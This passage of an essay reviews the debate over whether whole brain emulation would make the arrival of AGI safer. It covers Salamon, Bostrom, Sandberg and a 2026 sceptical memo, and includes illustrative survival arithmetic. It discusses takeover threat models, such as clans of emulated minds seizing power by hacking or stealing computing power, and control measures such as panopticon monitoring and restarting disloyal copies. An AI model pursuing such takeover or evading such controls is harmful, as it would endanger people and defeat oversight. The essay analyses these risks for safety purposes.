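Salamon and Carl Shulman made a fuller case in a joint talk at a 2011 conference on AGI. They worked for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2014), and later released the recording. Salamon begins *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* with the danger of synthetic AI, arguing that an intelligent system rearranges the world to suit its goals and that most large enough rearrangements would kill us.

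A copy of a person would start with that person's values, and its developers would know roughly what it could do because they know what people can do. They could therefore do much of the safety work in advance, by choosing whom to copy and designing institutions that give ordinary people reasons to behave well.

Developers might also be less tempted to trade safety for speed. A synthetic AI could be very capable and still have goals that nobody intended. A working emulation has to reproduce most of how the person it copies thinks, so it should keep most of that person's motives too.

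The most ambitious part of the argument is that emulations could have far more time to work on safety. Salamon imagines an arms race in which one side is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If that side's emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, they would have 4,000 years to design safety measures before anyone caught up. They would also find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were testing, since faster computers would speed up the emulations as well as the programs.

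A thousandfold speed-up looks far too high for early emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that an emulation on hardware like today's could run at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, an emulation would experience twenty years in four calendar years. Many copies could work in parallel, but they would have much less time to learn from one another's mistakes than Salamon hoped.

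If developers kept restarting one well-tested emulation, as in Shulman's superorganisms, the copies might also be easier to trust than a team of strangers. Salamon compared such a system to a panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate, and accepted that moral objections might prevent it.

### The second transition and neuromorphic AI

Emulation would not remove the need to deal with synthetic AGI. Salamon called emulation "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Unless somebody permanently stopped AGI research, the world would go through one dangerous transition when emulation arrived and another when AGI did.

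The human values that made emulation attractive might not last until the second transition. If an emulated mind became less loyal, a government could restart it from a saved copy. One clan of copies might take over, either by earning more than everyone else or by hacking. Salamon warned that brains might quickly become inhuman once developers started editing them. Competition could also erode human values more slowly, as Bostrom had feared in 2004.

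A project to build emulations might produce neuromorphic AI first. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three would also help people build AI that borrows the brain's methods. An engineer who understood how the cortex learns could use the same method in a new machine without scanning anyone, perhaps well before anyone could copy a person.

Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three routes, according to a 2017 paper by Daniel Eth. It would be messier than synthetic AI, and so harder to give the right goals. Unlike an emulation, it would not inherit a particular person's values.

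*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this problem is unavoidable, because nobody can reach whole emulations without first making partial ones that AI developers could use. It compares this to safety research on early forms of AGI, where publishing has sped up AI but a small group working in secret probably could not solve the safety problem alone.

The strength of this objection depends on how useful a partial emulation would be to an AI company. FHI researcher Stuart Armstrong remarked that the more people knew about neurobiology, the harder they generally thought it would be to get neuromorphic AI this way. This is somewhat reassuring, though neurobiologists may not be good judges of what AI engineers could do with a rough description of the brain.

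### What FHI and the Singularity Institute concluded

After the Singularity Institute's 2011 summit, most of its staff and a few others discussed the question for more than ten hours at a two-day workshop. They tentatively concluded that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because they thought that work on it would, if anything, bring superintelligence (machines far more capable than people) sooner and leave less time to prepare. The Institute admitted many shortcomings in how it had gathered opinions, and a critic pointed out that none of the participants seemed to be an academic neuroscientist.

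This conclusion is compatible with the 2009 poll, which was about whether the world would be safer if emulation came first. The workshop was about whether to work towards that. A person can hope that emulation comes first and still oppose funding it if the money would mostly help competing approaches.

FHI was more divided. Sandberg (2011) wrote in a December mailing-list post, *Organizations to "Speed Up" the Creation of AGI?*, that he and his colleagues had spent a month on the question and that the rational position was annoyingly uncertain. He personally wanted to accelerate uploading, but he thought the arguments that it would reduce risk were not much stronger than the arguments that it would increase risk.

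In a later online exchange, Armstrong wrote that FHI's position was "by no means uniform". His questioner reported that Armstrong had privately estimated a "weak consensus" for emulation among his colleagues. The questioner described a weak consensus against it at the Singularity Institute, and concluded that there was no strong case for pushing either way. In May 2014 the questioner added that Andrew Snyder-Beattie, FHI's project manager, had described a widespread consensus for slowing all research on artificial intelligence. Snyder-Beattie also said that FHI thought emulations could be less safe than mathematically constructed intelligences. Either opinion at FHI had shifted, or Armstrong and Snyder-Beattie had described it differently.

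Armstrong thought that a successful emulation would make it far easier to build safe AI. For example, a programmer could tell an AI to do whatever a particular emulated person would advise after thinking for a thousand subjective years. An emulation running at five times human speed would need two centuries for that, so in practice the AI would have to predict the advice. The programmer would also need an AI that reliably follows such an instruction, which is a large part of the problem emulation was supposed to help solve.

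Hanson did not share these worries about timing and favoured speeding up most of the work. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, a blog post from December 2011, he listed seven considerations and gave the most weight to two. One was that ems would make civilisation richer and harder to destroy, especially by disease. The other was that the transition would be least disruptive if computing power were the last piece to arrive, as in the roadmap's argument about the last bottleneck. He therefore wanted to hurry cell modelling most and scanning somewhat less, and he weakly favoured delaying computing.

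Hanson thought a single self-improving AI was unlikely to take over the world, while Salamon and her colleagues took that danger much more seriously. Their disagreement was therefore mostly about AI rather than emulation.

### When the software arrives late

Hans Moravec and others had argued that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI within a few decades. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined what would follow if the software took longer to develop than the hardware. Such a delay gives people time to prepare, but it can also make the eventual change more abrupt.

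If human-level software appears when $100 million buys just enough computing power to run one copy, the number of copies can grow only as fast as people build and pay for more machines. Suppose it appears twenty years later instead, and the price of computing has fallen tenfold every six and a half years, roughly as it has for supercomputers since 2008. The same $100 million would then run about 1,200 copies on the first day. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concludes that an early transition is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

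This weakens the Singularity Institute's reason for opposing emulation, though it doesn't refute it. Extra years are valuable if researchers use them to solve the safety problem. If they make little progress, waiting may mainly give the new minds more computers to run on.

Peter Eckersley and Sandberg applied similar reasoning to emulation in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), which they submitted in July 2013. They thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought a great deal depended on computer security. A new population of ems has to buy or rent its computing power if owners can keep control of their machines, but if attackers can easily steal that power, a hostile group could fill other people's computers with copies of its own members.

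Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg argued that openness would make emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. They leaned towards the hopeful view and tentatively recommended open science and free software. That advice conflicts with the worry about neuromorphic AI, because AI developers could read the same papers and use the same code.

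### Bostrom's analysis in *Superintelligence*

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three supposed advantages of developing emulation first: people would understand its abilities better, it would inherit human motives, and it would lead to a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual rise from human-level to superhuman machines.

He found the claim about abilities plausible for an unmodified emulation. But a person's abilities are a poor guide to how that person's mind would respond to enhancement, and careful programmers might design a synthetic AI whose development was easier to predict. Human motives might survive only in a very accurate copy, and they offer limited protection because people can be selfish and cruel. Even a decent person might behave badly after becoming far more intelligent and gaining a chance to rule the world.

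Bostrom was unsure whether emulation would lead to a slower takeoff. If it did, people would have more time to respond to problems, but competition among several powers would also be more likely. He doubted that such competition was desirable, partly for the same reasons he worried about evolution among emulated minds.

Bostrom's most important complication was the second transition, from emulation to synthetic AI. Mature synthetic AI would eventually outperform emulations, so emulation could only postpone the need to control it. If synthetic AI came first, a well-controlled superintelligence could manage the later arrival of emulation. Bostrom thought emulations would probably reduce the danger of the AI transition, but he found it very unclear whether this would make up for the added danger of the emulation transition.

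Sandberg's 2011 post compares the two orders of arrival by multiplying, for each one, the chance of surviving the first transition by the chance of surviving the second. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the method, and nobody has estimated the real values.

| Illustrative chance of survival | Synthetic AI first | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|
| First transition | 80% | 92% |
| Second transition | 98% | 88% |
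| Both | 78.4% | 81.0% |

With these numbers, emulation first is safer by about 2.6 percentage points. For this path to be safer, emulations have to raise the chance of surviving the AI transition from 80% to more than 85.2% (78.4 ÷ 92 ≈ 0.852), which means removing more than a quarter of the danger. Sandberg wrote that most people at FHI tended to doubt this, since emulations would add a lot of brainpower without being superintelligent. Salamon's argument about lead time was a reason to think they would help more.

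Money spent on emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, which changes the calculation. Suppose the chance of surviving a neuromorphic transition is 70%, followed by the same 98% for emulation, which gives 68.6% overall. Suppose also that, without a special effort, there is a 90% chance that synthetic AI comes first and a 10% chance that emulation does. A large research programme raises the chance for emulation to 15%, but it also creates a 5% chance that neuromorphic AI comes first.

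Without the programme, overall survival is

0.90 × 78.4% + 0.10 × 81.0% = 78.7%.

With the programme, it is

0.80 × 78.4% + 0.15 × 81.0% + 0.05 × 68.6% = 78.3%.

In this example, the programme makes the world slightly less safe, even though emulation arriving first is the safest outcome. To improve safety, it would have to add almost four times as much probability to emulation as to neuromorphic AI. Different guesses would reverse the result, and the calculation leaves out any effect the programme has on when AI arrives.

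Bostrom's conclusion was similarly conditional. He thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who was very pessimistic about people's ability to control synthetic AI, but not too worried about neuromorphic AI, competition between several powers or a second transition. That person would also have to expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, since otherwise extra effort was unlikely to change which came first.

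### The ethics of making emulations

These calculations treat emulations as a means of protecting people, but the emulations might themselves be able to suffer. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) examines what researchers would owe them, starting with emulated animals, because scientists will emulate animals long before they emulate people.

Nobody knows whether an emulated mouse would feel pain. Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation may have whatever mental properties the original had, and treat it accordingly. This caution would waste some time and be inconvenient if the emulation felt nothing, but wrongly assuming that it felt nothing could mean torturing an animal many times over.

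This rule would make virtual test animals somewhat less appealing as a product, though Sandberg and Bostrom thought they could attract early investors. A drug company could not treat a virtual mouse as a mere program. But it could, for example, switch off the simulated processes behind the mouse's pain without the side effects of a drug, which no laboratory can do for a living mouse.

Human emulations raise harder problems. The first ones would probably have faults, and a faulty copy of a person might be confused, distressed or unable to say what was wrong. Even if a volunteer consented to the scan, the copy would have to live with the result. The 2026 memo warns that small errors in how an emulation's synapses change could produce someone who is in effect drunk or insane. Deciding whether to switch off such a copy would be difficult, especially since a saved version might be repairable later.

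Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI welfare, spoke at the 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he considered whole brain emulation an easy case compared with other AI, because emulations would be so similar to humans that we could regard them as conscious and deserving of moral concern. People who hold the biological theory of consciousness would disagree. Even so, the case for caution is stronger for emulations than for a program that merely talks like a person.

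Several of the safety proposals also conflict with ethics. Restarting an em whenever its opinions change, or testing thousands of edited copies and deleting the failures, would be a terrible thing to do to a person. The case for trusting ems rests on their being like people, and the more like people they are, the harder it is to justify controlling them this way. Developers who gave up these methods would lose some of the safety that Salamon expected from emulation.

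In December 2025, the Carboncopies Foundation was drafting an ethics framework for emulation that covers informed consent, fair access for patients and the responsibilities of researchers over time. The foundation began this work partly because it had seen AI developers consider ethics only after their products were in use.

### After machine learning took the lead

When FHI and the Singularity Institute had this debate, it was reasonable to think that either emulation or AGI might come first. By the 2023 workshop, the organisers were asking whether emulation could still arrive in time to matter. They described it as software that would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", and listed three conditions for using it to reduce the danger from AI. AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and that effort must not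 create other serious risks or ethical problems.

The participants disagreed about how close AGI was, but they tended to regard short timelines as plausible. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), had cut her estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five. She thought emulation might be useful but warned that regulation and moral objections could slow it, and she wanted researchers to keep some technical findings confidential. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued that emulation had to cost no more than AGI to be economically viable.

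Some hopes at the workshop were more modest than copying a team of safety researchers, such as using emulations to help people supervise AI systems or to supply feedback during training. Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI* suggests that emulation could teach us enough about human nature to make alignment possible. It also acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on the best path and don't know how much money or time any path would take.

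Max Schons began researching emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of AI. In his Asimov Press essay, he says he once hoped to transfer thought and behaviour from human brains into AI models so that the models would share our values. He is now "less certain" of that motive, given the speed of AI development. He still wants to build emulations because they could let scientists run some experiments on software before trying them on animals, and help them study how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness.

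*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is much more sceptical. The memo predicts AGI within twenty years, probably within five to ten. It estimates that the first human emulation would then take at least six months, and more realistically over a year, even with superintelligent help. Someone would have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on mice, and slice and scan a human brain, and more intelligence would not make the neurons mature much faster.

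The first emulations would also be very expensive. The memo estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a central cost estimate of about $40,000 an hour. At one to five times human speed, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Copying trusted people to supervise AI would therefore make little sense unless the task required an emulated human.

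The memo also questions whether an emulation would deserve more trust than a synthetic AI, because by then developers would have spent far more effort on testing and aligning AI systems and would have better tools for examining their inner workings. The first point is strong, but the second is weaker because an emulation is also software, and its developers could record every simulated neuron. They would still have to learn what the recordings meant, and enhancing a brain without damaging its owner's character might be even harder.

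Another argument in the memo is that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, so nobody needs to study an emulation. This seems right if the aim is to find out what people value. But Salamon originally hoped for a machine that shares those values, and a system can predict what a kind person would do without having any inclination to do it.

Machine learning's lead has also weakened the main argument against emulation research. The most capable AI systems now do not depend on detailed maps of the brain, so a partial emulation would probably add less to their progress than people feared in 2011. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. An unexpected discovery about how brains learn from so little data could have a larger effect, but AI companies no longer need one to make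 progress.

The memo sees one situation in which emulation could matter. Governments might agree on a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI, and it might last long enough for people to build emulations and use them. To estimate the value of spending $100 million now, the memo assumes that this would bring emulation forward by 0.3 months. It puts the chance that those days would make the difference, by letting emulation arrive before the moratorium collapsed, at about 0.3%. It then allows a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10% chance that world politics permits a moratorium, and a ten-point reduction in existential risk if everything works:

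0.003 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.000003.

The expected reduction in risk is three in a million. The author, who used the language model Claude extensively for such estimates, calls the calculation deliberately stylised. Raising both of the 10% guesses to 50% would make the result 25 times as large, but still less than one in ten thousand.
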